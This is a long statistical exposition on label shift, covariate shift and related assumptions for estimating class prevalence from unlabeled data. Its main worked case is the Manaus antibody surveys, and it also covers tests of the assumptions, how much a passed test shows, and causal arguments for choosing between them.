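One month's positive and negative results could not reveal the shift, but the readings contained more information. Buss and colleagues also counted donors with readings above 0.4, a lower cutoff they tried in order to recover some of the lost sensitivity. Subtracting the number of donors above 1.4 from this count gives the number of weak readings, those between 0.4 and 1.4. Weak readings made up 3.2% of the February donations and 7.8% of the readings from milder patients early in recovery. Under label shift, the share of weak readings in any month should therefore lie between 3.2% and 7.8%, whatever the prevalence, apart from sampling error.

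The share of weak readings was 4.6% in April, 6.0% in May, 8.0% in June, 14.1% in July and 20.9% in August. The August share was higher than the 15.0% among the São Paulo blood donors, the validation group with the most weak readings. Someone who saw only the August readings from Manaus could therefore have rejected label shift without diagnosing any donors.

The two cutoffs also gave contradictory estimates for August, although they had agreed to within a percentage point in May. After correction for each cutoff's sensitivity and specificity, the estimated August prevalence was 45.7% with the lower cutoff and 30.1% with the standard one. Lowering the cutoff recovered some of the missed infections, but the estimate still fell from 55.3% in June, so it did not solve the problem of lost sensitivity.

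An excess of weak readings does not show which class has changed, because people who never had the virus might also produce more of them, for example after an infection that triggers similar antibodies. The excess may also be temporary. As antibodies continue to fade, readings drop below 0.4, where nearly all readings from never-infected people lie, and the shift becomes harder to see even in the full readings.

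### Correcting for waning

Because the positive rate could not separate prevalence from sensitivity, Buss and colleagues had to assume a pattern of antibody loss. In their model, the chance of turning negative shrinks by a constant factor with each month after recovery. They chose this factor, and the share of people who eventually turn negative, to give the fewest new infections in July and August without making any month's count negative. The fitted factor was 0.735 and the share was 96%, so a quarter of recovered people turn negative in the first month and 58% within three.

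The correction then works forward month by month. Without the correction for waning, estimated prevalence rose by 7.6 percentage points between May and June. In the model, about 11.3% of the population turned negative over the same period, so 18.9% must have been newly infected. Between July and August the estimate fell by 9.9 points, and in the model waning accounts for the whole decline.

The flat 66.1% in July and August is therefore weak evidence that infections had stopped, because the researchers looked for parameters that would make estimated infections stop. They defended the assumption that infections had stopped by pointing to the few confirmed cases and deaths in those months, but warned that the fitted parameters could reflect other influences and should not be taken as actual rates of antibody loss. The final October estimate of 76.0% had a wide 95% interval, from 66.6% to 97.9%.

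Two years later, much of the same team replaced the assumed curve with measurements. Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, used data from 7,675 repeat blood donors in Manaus. Half of the donors who became positive were negative again within 203 days, compared with 280 days for recovering patients who had had symptoms. Using the patients' slower rate would have underestimated the number of infections, so spectrum bias affected the correction for waning as well as the initial sensitivity.

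Their formula extends the Rogan-Gladen equation to a sensitivity that depends on time. Let u_k be the share of the population infected in week k, r(j) the share of initially positive people who are still positive j weeks later, and s₀ the sensitivity soon after infection. The expected positive rate in week n is

q_n(+) = s₀ Σ_k r(n − k) u_k + (1 − specificity)(1 − Σ_k u_k),

where both sums run over the weeks up to n. If nobody ever loses antibodies, r is always 1 and the equation reduces to the original one.

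For December 2020, the ordinary correction gave 36.1%, and the new method gave 75.0%, with a 95% interval of 70.8% to 80.3%. The higher figure implies that the test was detecting about 45% of past infections, although its sensitivity soon after infection was 90.6% at the lower cutoff used in that study. Data from repeat donors could not be used to estimate s₀, because infected donors who never test positive cannot be identified. Prete and colleagues took it from patients with symptoms and acknowledged that it was probably too high for blood donors.

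### Objections to the estimate

A household survey in Manaus had found antibodies in only 14% of a random sample of 250 people in June, compared with 52.5% of donors after correction. Buss and colleagues replied that the survey was too small to measure a single city and had used a less sensitive rapid test. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since with 250 people it is only about four percentage points either way, or somewhat more if infections clustered in neighbourhoods. The rapid test is a better explanation. The preprint notes that the survey had already been corrected for the test's known errors, but argues that the test probably performed worse on finger-prick blood. To account for the whole gap, the test's sensitivity would have had to be about a quarter of the assumed value. Buss and colleagues were thus attributing the household survey's low figure partly to a test that was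 less sensitive than assumed, the same kind of failure that had affected the donor survey.

Cesar Victora, a co-author of the household survey, reviewed the preprint and objected that using blood donors might have biased the result. He also found the suggestion of herd immunity hard to reconcile with rising cases. Amigo's *Study Estimates 76 Percent of Brazilian City Exposed to SARS-CoV-2* reports that outside experts urged caution about the final figure too.

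Donors differ from the city's population in several ways. Men gave most of the blood and were more often positive than women, at 40.5% compared with 30.5% between May and August. Weighting corrects for that, but not for the exclusion of people with recent symptoms or for donors being more careful about their health. Buss and colleagues argued that both would make the estimate too low. They also pointed to São Paulo, where a random household survey found antibodies in 11.4% of people in June and the donor survey found them in 11.9%. This agreement is weaker evidence about Manaus, because the São Paulo team selected donors by neighbourhood to match the population, while the Manaus blood bank tested consecutive donors and had postcodes for only about half of them.

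The researchers narrowed their claims about who the estimate covers. Ester Sabino, one of the study's leaders, told SciDev.Net in *Brazil city might have reached herd immunity* that prevalence did not differ between younger and older donors, so the team assumed it was the same for everyone. In the *Science* paper, they "cautiously" extended the results only to people aged 16 to 69 and expected lower rates among children and the elderly. In the later study, Prete and colleagues found that by July 2020 infections in Manaus had been more common among donors under 45.

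Manaus then had a second wave, which peaked around New Year 2021. A wave of that size needs explaining if three-quarters of the city had already had the virus. Prete and colleagues attribute it to the Gamma variant, which spread more easily and could partly evade immunity, and they cite an estimate that 14% to 39% of infections in the second wave were reinfections. Using infection fatality rates rather than antibodies, *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* estimates that 77.1% of the city had caught the virus by late May 2021, after both waves. That would imply considerably fewer infections in 2020 than the donor studies found, although the estimate depends on how accurately the model's fatality rates describe Manaus.

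## Tests of the label-shift assumption and what a pass shows

An operator with unlabeled target inputs can test whether label shift holds, or can assume that it holds and test whether the class priors have changed. The two tests are easy to confuse because both compare the target with the source and produce a p-value. Vaz and colleagues point out the difference when they introduce a test of the label-shift assumption. Earlier tests, including one by Lipton and colleagues, assume label shift and check only whether the class priors have changed.

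### Testing whether the priors have changed

The test by Lipton and colleagues, black-box shift detection, compares how often a classifier gives each output in the source and in the target. They prove that q(ŷ) = p(ŷ) exactly when q(y) = p(y), under the same conditions as black-box shift estimation, because an invertible confusion matrix maps different priors to different output frequencies. The operator can therefore apply any standard two-sample test to the outputs, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

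Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, with 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets, which made fives more common in the test set. When they removed none, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. When they removed half, the test detected the change more often than a test that compared the images directly, and almost as often as one that compared the true labels, which an operator would not have.

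The proof and the experiment assume label shift. The table shows the method applied to the screening test, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in the source data.

| Target | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Positive outputs | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 18% | 90% | 20.3% | 18% |
| Prevalence has risen under label shift | 50% | 90% | 47.5% | 50% |
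| 40% of diseased patients look healthy | 30% | 56% | 20.3% | 18% |
| Half of diseased patients look healthy | 18% | 47.5% | 12.7% | 9% |

With enough patients, the operator reaches the right conclusion about the priors in the two targets where label shift holds, but misses the rise in prevalence to 30% in a third. In the last target, the operator finds a highly significant change and concludes that the disease has become half as common, although its prevalence is still 18%.

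Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a classifier only when this test indicates a shift. In the last target, the correction would increase the error. For a patient with a negative result, the source data give a 2.3% probability of disease. Recalibrating to a prevalence of 9% lowers this to 1.0%, but the true probability is 10.8%.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a paper on tests that combine labeled data with unlabeled inputs, states explicitly that the meaning of a rejection depends on what the operator assumes. If p(x|y) is fixed, a change in the inputs must come from a change in the priors. If p(x) is fixed instead, any departure from the original distribution must come from a change in p(y|x). The statistical procedure is the same in both cases.

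### Comparing reweighted source inputs with target inputs

An operator can test the label-shift assumption by reweighting the source data to match the estimated target priors, then checking whether the source and target inputs have the same distribution. Lipton and colleagues describe such a check in an appendix. Under label shift, w(y) p(x, y) = q(x, y), where p is the source distribution, q is the target distribution, and w(y) = q(y) / p(y) is the weight of class y. Weighting each source case by w(y) therefore gives the source inputs the same distribution as the target inputs.

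1. Estimate the weights by black-box shift estimation.
2. Choose a feature map φ, which reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers, and a kernel, a function that measures how similar two such lists are.
3. Use the kernel to represent each case as a vector. Average these vectors over the source cases, using the weights, and over the target cases, without weights.
4. Compute the squared distance between the two averages and compare it with the distance that sampling error would produce.

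With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the two averages are equal only if the weighted source features and the target features have the same distribution. Lipton and colleagues say the distance between the averages should be of the same order as the statistical error, which depends on the two sample sizes and the error in the estimated weights. They do not give an exact threshold. Their experiments cover detecting changed priors, estimating weights and correcting classifiers, but not this check.

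They introduce it with the claim that "we can test whether the label-shift assumption is a good approximation". The argument they give supports something weaker, namely that the distance will be small if the assumption is true or nearly true. It will also be small after an invisible shift. Suppose the target inputs are a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions with weights π̂(y), which need not be the true priors. Black-box shift estimation then finds ŵ(y) = π̂(y) / p(y), and the weighted source inputs have the distribution

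Σ_y ŵ(y) p(x, y) = Σ_y π̂(y) p(x|y) = q(x).

The two averages therefore agree in large samples, whether or not p(x|y) has changed. When 40% of diseased patients look healthy and prevalence is 30%, both estimated weights are 1, and the check compares two samples from the same distribution.

The check can detect a violation of label shift only if φ contains information that the weight estimation did not use. If φ keeps only the classifier's predicted class, and the operator uses the same source cases to estimate the weights and to run the check, the two averages agree exactly, even in small samples, because black-box shift estimation sets the weights to make them agree.

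Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways of detecting shifts in medical images. Comparing the classifier's outputs detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients in sets of chest X-rays. It detected 25% of scanner changes in a set of mammograms, with 250 examinations to test. Comparing features from trained neural networks detected at least 80%. Networks trained without labels were best at finding subtle changes, probably because a network trained for diagnosis discards details that do not help with diagnosis. For changes in prevalence, however, the outputs were more sensitive than the features.

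### Fitting a mixture to the classifier's scores

Vaz and colleagues developed a consistency test with a proper p-value, and wrote that they knew of no other test of the assumption. The test uses a single number g computed from each input, such as a classifier's estimated probability of disease. They define "weak prior shift" to mean that the distribution of g within each class stays the same. This condition is weaker than label shift because other aspects of the inputs may change, and it is sufficient for their estimator of prevalence.

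Their Proposition 14 states that under weak prior shift there is a number π between 0 and 1 for which

q(g) = π p(g|1) + (1 − π) p(g|0).

This is the label-shift mixture equation with g in place of the input, and it is derived in the same way. The test checks for evidence that no such π exists. Its statistic T is the smallest distance between the distribution of target scores and any mixture of the two source distributions. The distance can be the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.

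T is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, so Vaz and colleagues use simulation to find out how large it would be by chance:

1. Compute T for the real data and estimate the prevalence in the target.
2. Estimate a smooth density for the source scores in each class.
3. Draw artificial source scores from the two densities, and artificial target scores from their mixture at the estimated prevalence. Weak prior shift holds in these data by construction.
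4. Compute T for the artificial data, and repeat the simulation many times.
5. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

The last inequality in the printed algorithm is backwards, so a worse fit would give a higher p-value. Reversing the inequality sign in the implementation corrects this.

Vaz and colleagues tested the method at a 5% significance level on simulated scores from four families of distributions, with a prevalence of 20% in the source and 60% in the target. In the Gaussian version, the source scores had a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negative cases and 2 for positive cases. The positive cases stayed the same in the target, while the mean γ of the negative cases varied. Weak prior shift held only at γ = 0, where the test rejected it about 5% of the time. Power was high wherever the target scores could not be a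 mixture of the two source score distributions, but it dropped at some values of γ where the assumption was false.

Their counterexample, in which both target classes look like the positive class of the source, explains why. It occurs here at γ = 2, where the equation in Proposition 14 holds with π = 1 even though weak prior shift does not hold. A classifier that labels every score above 1 as positive is 84% accurate in the source, but in this target its accuracy is 57% and its specificity is 16%. The estimated prevalence is 100%, although the true prevalence is 60%.

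Values of γ between 0 and 2 violate the equation, but sometimes only slightly. At γ = 1, the same classifier's specificity is only 50%, yet the cumulative distribution of scores in a mixture with 80% positive cases stays within about four percentage points of the target distribution. In a sample of 200 target cases, chance regularly produces gaps of that size.

Vaz and colleagues correctly note that weak prior shift implies the hypothesis they test, so the test has the correct false-alarm rate as a test of weak prior shift. They add that the hypothesis may also hold when weak prior shift does not.

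### How many of the equations can be checked

Counting the conditions that label shift imposes shows how much of the assumption a consistency test can check. Suppose we divide the possible inputs into m cells, such as ten ranges of a blood value. (Here m is the number of cells, not the number of target inputs.) Within each class, the shares of the cells sum to one, so m − 1 of them are free. Label shift requires each free share to be the same in the target as in the source, which gives k(m − 1) equations for k classes.

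The unlabeled target inputs supply only m − 1 free numbers, the overall shares of the cells. Fitting the class priors uses up k − 1 of them, provided that the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent. This leaves

(m − 1) − (k − 1) = m − k

equations to check. With ten cells and two classes, label shift imposes 18 equations, and the inputs can check eight. The other ten correspond to the labeling rule, which assigns a probability of disease to each of the ten cells.

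| Data | Cells | Classes | Equations | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative result | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low, medium or high reading | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten ranges of a blood value | 10 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted class from a ten-class classifier | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Thousand cells, ten classes | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 990 |

Dividing the inputs more finely adds checkable equations, but it adds at least as many uncheckable ones. With k classes, the checkable share is always below 1/k, which is half for two classes and a tenth for ten.

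The blood test with three readings gives one equation that can be checked. Under label shift, the proportion of low readings is 0.7 minus 0.6 times the prevalence. If 40% of target readings are low, the prevalence must be 50%, and 25% of the readings must be medium. A large target sample with 40% low and 29% medium readings would refute label shift, even though a different prevalence could produce 29% medium readings.

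*Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (Tasche, 2024) treats the same equations as a way to estimate the priors. Estimation needs only k − 1 equations in addition to the requirement that the priors sum to one. With more than k equations, a finite sample may have no exact solution, and many methods choose the priors that come closest to satisfying them all. A consistency test measures the remaining misfit, so operators using these methods could report it with little extra work.

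If an operator keeps only a classifier's predicted classes, there are as many output frequencies as class weights to estimate. When the confusion matrix is invertible, some set of weights always reproduces the target frequencies exactly, so an exact fit doesn't test the label-shift assumption. The only possible warning is a negative weight, since no class can have a negative share of the cases. If 3% of 1,000 target patients test positive in the screening example, the estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −2.4%. Even if no patient had the disease, 5% should test positive, and 3% is almost three standard errors below that. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, and Vaz and colleagues limit their estimates to between 0 and 1. Both steps are sensible for estimation, because small negative values often result from chance, but an operator should look at the original values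 first.

In the Manaus antibody survey, counting weak readings separately added a third category. This provided the only equation that could be checked, and the August readings violated it.

### The value of a pass

How much a pass should reassure an operator depends on how likely the operator considered each explanation before the test. Suppose a hospital's inputs have changed, and the operator assigns a probability of 50% to label shift, 30% to a violation the test could detect, such as a new scanner that alters the images, and 20% to a violation it could not detect. These figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would need labeled data from past shifts to estimate them.

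The consistency test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90% against visible violations. An invisible shift passes 95% of the time, exactly as often as label shift does, because the test receives data with the same distribution in both cases. For 1,000 such situations, the expected results are these:

| Explanation | Before the test | Pass | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 475 | 25 |
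| Visible violation | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Invisible shift | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 695 | 305 |

After a pass, the probability of label shift is 475 / 695, or 68%. The probability of an invisible shift also rises, from 20% to 27%, because most visible violations fail the test. Label shift is 2.5 times as likely as an invisible shift both before and after the test.

A test with perfect power would remove the remaining 30 visible violations and raise the probability of label shift to 475 / 665, or 71%. In general, if label shift has prior probability a and invisible shifts have prior probability c, a pass cannot raise the probability of label shift above a / (a + c). A larger sample brings the probability after a pass closer to this limit but does not change the limit.

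The limit depends heavily on which kinds of violation the operator expects. The next table keeps the probability of label shift at 50% and divides the remaining 50% differently among the kinds of violation.

| Visible violation | Invisible shift | Label shift after a pass, 90% power | Label shift after a pass, perfect power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 84% | 91% |
| 30% | 20% | 68% | 71% |
| 5% | 45% | 52% | 53% |

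A pass is good evidence for an operator who is mainly worried about scanners, but the test is almost useless if the main worry is a new reference standard that changes the diagnoses without changing the patients' measurements.

Published accuracy figures can make a pass look more informative than it is. When only the prevalence had changed, the program by Roschewitz and colleagues identified the shift in 85% of cases with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. The probability that a verdict of "prevalence shift" is correct also depends on how often other shifts receive it. The experiments included changes in the patients' sex, the scanner and the source of the images, alone or combined with a change in prevalence, and the program recognised 85% of the combined shifts with 1,000 images. The experiments included no invisible shifts, so they do not show how often such shifts receive that verdict.

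### The case for testing

A rejection is much more informative than a pass. In the example, a rejection raises the probability that the label-shift assumption is false from 50% to 92%. That is a strong reason not to recalibrate, and the operator needs no new diagnoses to obtain it. But a rejection doesn't show how harmful the change is. With a large sample, the test may detect a slight change in image brightness that doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

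A pass is also useful because it reduces the probability of a visible violation from 30% to 4%. Many common problems are visible, including changed equipment and damaged files. A hospital that skips the test will sometimes recalibrate when the inputs already show that it should not.

The case for giving invisible shifts a low prior probability depends on what changed. An invisible shift must satisfy every checkable equation, and with 1,000 cells and two classes there are 998 of them. If class-conditional distributions changed in random directions, almost none of the changes would satisfy them all. This argument is persuasive for a change of scanner, because there is no reason to expect a new scanner to make diseased patients look exactly like the healthy patients in the source. It fails for a change in the reference standard, which leaves the measurements unchanged, so all 998 equations hold.

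*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes a related argument more precise. It warns that matching the distributions of inputs does not in general match the class-conditional distributions, but it also describes conditions under which it does, for problems where the class causes the inputs. With two classes, suppose the target inputs are a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions with weights π and 1 − π. Rearranging the equation so that each side contains only one class gives

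q(1) q(x|1) − π p(x|1) = (1 − π) p(x|0) − q(0) q(x|0).

The condition is that no combination of the two distributions for diseased patients equals a combination of the two for healthy patients, unless both combinations are zero. If this condition holds, both sides of the equation must be zero. Each distribution sums to one, so π = q(1) and both class-conditional distributions are unchanged, which means a perfect fit would prove label shift.

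The screening example violates this condition. With a prevalence of 30%, the left side is 0.3 q(x|1) − 0.18 p(x|1), which equals 0.12 p(x|0). To rule out such a violation, the operator needs information about q(x|1), the distribution of target patients with the disease, that unlabeled inputs cannot provide. Medical knowledge sometimes provides it. For example, a fracture plainly visible on an X-ray is unlikely to start looking like healthy bone.

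Medical knowledge might also put an upper bound on the share of cases that have changed. Lecestre studies targets in which label shift holds except for a small share of contaminated cases. He proves that the performance of the maximum-likelihood estimate of the priors depends on the size of that share, not on what the contaminated cases look like. Someone confident that the share is tiny can therefore worry less about invisible changes when estimating prevalence. In the screening example, 12% of target patients have the new form of the disease, and the estimated prevalence is 12 percentage points too low.

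### Confirming a correction with labels

A test that uses target labels may still leave the label-shift assumption unexamined if it is designed to check a correction. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, considers an operator who has already chosen new priors, perhaps from expert knowledge, and receives labeled outcomes one at a time. For each outcome, the operator divides the corrected model's probability for the true label by the original model's. The operator multiplies these ratios and confirms the correction when the product exceeds 1/α. If the original model's probabilities are right, the chance that the product ever crosses that threshold is at most α. The operator can therefore check the result after every case without increasing the risk of wrongly confirming the correction.

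Suppose an expert in the screening example proposes correcting the prevalence from 18% to 30%. That is the true prevalence, but label shift is false because 40% of diseased patients look healthy. The ratios are as follows:

| Test result | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Negative | 1.91 | 0.98 |

Each diseased patient with a negative result almost doubles the product, and such patients are far more common than the original model predicts. With α = 5%, the product has to exceed 20 to confirm the correction. The logarithm of the ratio averages 0.069 per patient in this target, so confirmation would take roughly 45 diagnoses.

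The confirmation is correct in the sense Choi intends, which is that the corrected predictions are better than the original ones. He explains that a different correction in the same direction might also have passed. For patients with negative results, the correction raises the predicted probability of disease from 2.3% to 4.3%, but the true figure is 16.6%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, no choice of priors would give the right probabilities for both positive and negative results.

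## Label shift and covariate shift fitted to the same inputs

An operator can obtain a prevalence from unlabeled inputs by assuming either label shift or covariate shift. Under covariate shift, each input keeps its probability of disease, so the operator averages those probabilities over the target inputs. The two assumptions usually give different prevalences for the same data.

In the target where 47.5% of screening results are positive, the label-shift calculation gave a prevalence of 50%. Under covariate shift, with the test result as the only input, 79.8% of patients with positive results and 2.26% of those with negative results have the disease, as in the source, so the prevalence is 0.475 × 0.798 + 0.525 × 0.0226, or 39.1%.

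| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Disease after a positive result | 94.7% | 79.8% |
| Disease after a negative result | 9.5% | 2.3% |

Among 1,000 patients, a hospital would expect 50 missed cases under label shift and 12 under covariate shift. Sensitivity and specificity differ between the two because covariate shift changes the class-conditional distributions. Positive results become more common both among people with the disease and among people without it. The target inputs are still a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions, which makes this covariate shift an invisible shift.

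Under covariate shift, the answer also depends on which inputs are used. Label shift in the full blood values carries over to the positive and negative results, but covariate shift may not. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states that covariate shift carries over to a summary of the inputs, for every possible target, only if the summary keeps all the information the inputs contain about the label. An operator who has the full blood values should therefore average the probabilities based on those values.

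### Identical density ratios

Covariate shift fits any target whose inputs also occur in the source, so a comparison of inputs can never reject it. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, compared it with an assumption that fits nearly as many targets, which he called identical density ratios. For two classes, the density ratio R(x) is how many times as common an input is among diseased patients as among healthy ones. The assumption is that this ratio stays the same:

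q(x|1) / q(x|0) = p(x|1) / p(x|0) = R(x).

Label shift keeps both class-conditional distributions fixed, so it implies identical density ratios. The weaker assumption of identical density ratios lets both distributions change, provided that they change by the same factor at each input.

Write π for the target prevalence. Since q(x) = π q(x|1) + (1 − π) q(x|0), the assumption gives

q(x|0) = q(x) / (1 + π(R(x) − 1)) and q(x|1) = R(x) q(x|0).

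Each distribution must sum to one. For a prevalence between 0 and 1, this happens exactly when

Σ_x q(x) (R(x) − 1) / (1 + π(R(x) − 1)) = 0.

The left side falls as π rises if the two classes differ. It therefore crosses zero for some π between 0 and 1 only if it is positive at π = 0 and negative at π = 1, so Σ q(x) R(x) and Σ q(x) / R(x) must both exceed one. If either condition fails, the equation has no admissible solution, and identical density ratios cannot describe the target.

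In the screening example, R is 18 for a positive result and 0.105 for a negative one. Both conditions hold when between 5% and 90% of results are positive, the same range as under label shift. The ranges match because, with only two possible results, the two ratios determine the sensitivity and specificity, so the two assumptions are equivalent. If 3% of results are positive, neither of these assumptions fits, but covariate shift does, with a prevalence of 4.6%.

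The assumptions differ once there are three possible readings. A target with 40% low, 29% medium and 31% high readings violates label shift, but the assumption of identical density ratios fits it exactly, with a prevalence of 47.4%.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, source | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Diseased, target | 9.6% | 35.2% | 55.2% |
| Healthy, source | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
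| Healthy, target | 67.4% | 23.4% | 9.2% |
| Factor of change in both groups | 0.96 | 1.17 | 0.92 |

Covariate shift also fits these readings exactly, and with a source prevalence of 18% it gives a target prevalence of 26.0%. An operator who has rejected label shift must still choose between 26% and 47%. Tasche concludes that labeled training data and unlabeled test features cannot show which of the two assumptions is more appropriate. A consistency test would seldom reject identical density ratios. Label shift requires between 20% and 30% of readings to be medium, while identical density ratios can fit a target in which 80% are medium and the rest are evenly divided.

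For two classes, Tasche proves that the covariate-shift estimate always lies between the source prevalence and the estimate under identical density ratios. If label shift holds, the relationship is exact:

covariate-shift estimate = (1 − α) p(1) + απ,

where α is the variance of p(1|x) in the source divided by p(1)(1 − p(1)). It is 0 for uninformative inputs and 1 for inputs that determine the label. In the screening example α is 0.66, so an operator who wrongly assumes covariate shift detects about two-thirds of the rise from 18% to 50%.

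With less informative inputs, the gap can be much larger. Tasche gives a fictitious mortgage portfolio in which α is 0.077. The lender lost about 2.5% of its lending last year. This year, loans that exceed the value of the property have risen from 10.3% to 13.3% of the total. The forecast loss is 2.8% under covariate shift, 7.1% under identical density ratios, and 7.3% under a formula that assumes label shift. Label shift doesn't fit this portfolio, because a loss rate of 7.3% would put about 28% of lending in loans worth 90% to 100% of the property, and the actual figure is 24.2%. Covariate shift and identical density ratios both fit exactly, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5.

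Tasche suggests computing estimates under both label shift and covariate shift when causation is unclear, to gauge the possible range of outcomes. The true value may still lie outside that range, because other assumptions fit the same inputs.

### Factorizable joint shift

In 2021, He, Yang and Wang proposed an assumption that includes both label shift and covariate shift, which they hoped would spare operators the choice. Under factorizable joint shift,

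q(x, y) = p(x, y) u(x) v(y),

where u depends only on the input and v only on the label. Covariate shift is the case in which v is constant, and label shift is the case in which u is constant. For any positive v, the operator can fit the target inputs exactly by choosing

u(x) = q(x) / Σ_y p(x, y) v(y).

Multiplying v by a constant makes no difference, because u shrinks to compensate. With two classes, it is enough to set v to 1 for healthy patients and r for diseased ones. The odds of disease then change by the same factor for every input:

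q(1|x) / q(0|x) = r · p(1|x) / p(0|x).

Every row below gives 47.5% positive results.

| r | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.1% | 98.1% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 39.1% | 97.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| 4.56 (label shift) | 50.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 73.9% | 98.4% | 82.8% |

In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche (2022) showed that unlabeled data do not identify the shift without further assumptions. Tasche therefore recommended caution with the estimation method proposed by He and colleagues. His 2023 paper states the strongest form of the result for two classes, which is that for any target inputs and any prevalence between 0 and 1, some factorizable joint shift fits both. This holds because the prevalence in the table rises continuously from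 near 0% towards 100% as r increases from zero, provided that each input can occur with either label.

In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) extends the analysis to numerical labels and proves that every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, generalising an observation by Dong and colleagues. For r = 2, the label shift raises the prevalence from 18% to 30.5%, which makes 30.9% of results positive. The covariate shift then raises the share of positive results to 47.5% without changing the probability of disease given each result. This could plausibly happen in a hospital if an epidemic begins and doctors then start referring patients with more suspicious symptoms. The inputs do not reveal how much each step contributed.

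When labels are numerical and there are too few distinct inputs, more than one label distribution can fit the same input data, even assuming label shift. In one of Tasche's examples, the label follows a normal distribution in the source and the input has only two values, one of which rises in frequency from 15.5% to 40%. He ran a maximum-likelihood procedure for label shift from three starting points. Each run reproduced the 40% almost perfectly, but the three estimated label distributions were visibly different, and none matched the one implied by covariate shift.

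Factorizable joint shift still excludes most of the possible targets. For example, when 40% of diseased patients look healthy, the odds of disease rise by a factor of 1.2 after a positive result and 8.6 after a negative one, but factorizable joint shift requires the same factor r for both results.

### Classes that do not overlap

Label shift and covariate shift agree if no input can occur with both labels. The probability of disease given an input is then always 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds by r has no effect. Each input keeps its old label under label shift, covariate shift and every other factorizable joint shift. A screening test with 99% sensitivity and specificity nearly meets this condition. If the source prevalence is 18% and 47.5% of target results are positive, label shift implies a target prevalence of 47.4% and covariate shift implies 45.5%.

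A highly accurate classifier therefore makes the choice between these assumptions less important, but it can still fail if the labels change arbitrarily. Under factorizable joint shift, an input cannot have a label that it never had in the source, because q(x, y) is zero wherever p(x, y) is. Arbitrary label changes are not restricted in this way. For example, if a new reference standard finds disease in patients with blood values that only healthy patients had in the source, even a test that was perfect there will miss them.

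### Choosing by causal direction

Knowing whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label might settle the choice between label shift and covariate shift when the input data alone cannot. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. A change in one is therefore no reason to expect a change in the other.

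If the inputs cause the label, a change in p(x) should not affect p(y|x), which is covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of using a DNA sequence to predict how cells splice genes, since the splicing machinery may work the same way in species with different genomes. If the label causes the inputs, a change in p(y) should not affect p(x|y), which is label shift. For label shift, they give the example of handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 produces the image.

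Knowledge of the causal direction comes from outside the data, so it can help choose between label shift and covariate shift when no test on the inputs can. In the screening example, disease alters blood values, which supports label shift and a prevalence of 50% rather than 39.1%. The direction is sometimes harder to determine. If a radiologist assigns the label by looking at the X-ray, the image causes the label, even though the disease caused the image.

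Even when the label is known to cause the inputs, a new distribution of inputs could come from a change in p(y) or in p(x|y). Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that the operator must first decide which one changed, and their method for doing so needs further assumptions, such as additive Gaussian noise. In Manaus, infection caused the antibodies, so an operator following the causal argument would have chosen label shift, even though p(x|y) was changing as the antibodies faded.

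The evidence for the argument is also indirect. Schölkopf and colleagues say that their paper proves no theorems. Their empirical evidence is a reanalysis of three earlier studies of semi-supervised learning, which uses additional unlabeled inputs to improve a classifier. The reanalysis tests a different consequence of the causal assumption and provides little evidence about how often mechanisms stay fixed in deployed systems.

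A hidden common cause can defeat the argument altogether. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that there is none, and they credit Storkey with describing cases in which both parts change because the data sets differ in a common cause. The screening test could be such a case if its results depend on age:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
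| Specificity | 97.5% | 77% |
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target patients | 20% | 80% |

In the source, these figures average to the same prevalence of 18%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% as before. In the target, about 47.5% of results are positive. Nothing has changed within either age group, but the true prevalence is 42%, while assuming label shift gives 50% and assuming covariate shift gives 39%. Specificity has fallen to 83%, which violates label shift, and the probability of disease after a negative result has risen from 2.3% to 8.0%, which violates covariate shift. Accuracy is about 86%, lower than either assumption predicts. If the hospital records each patient's age, it can solve the problem easily, because covariate shift holds for the test result and age together.

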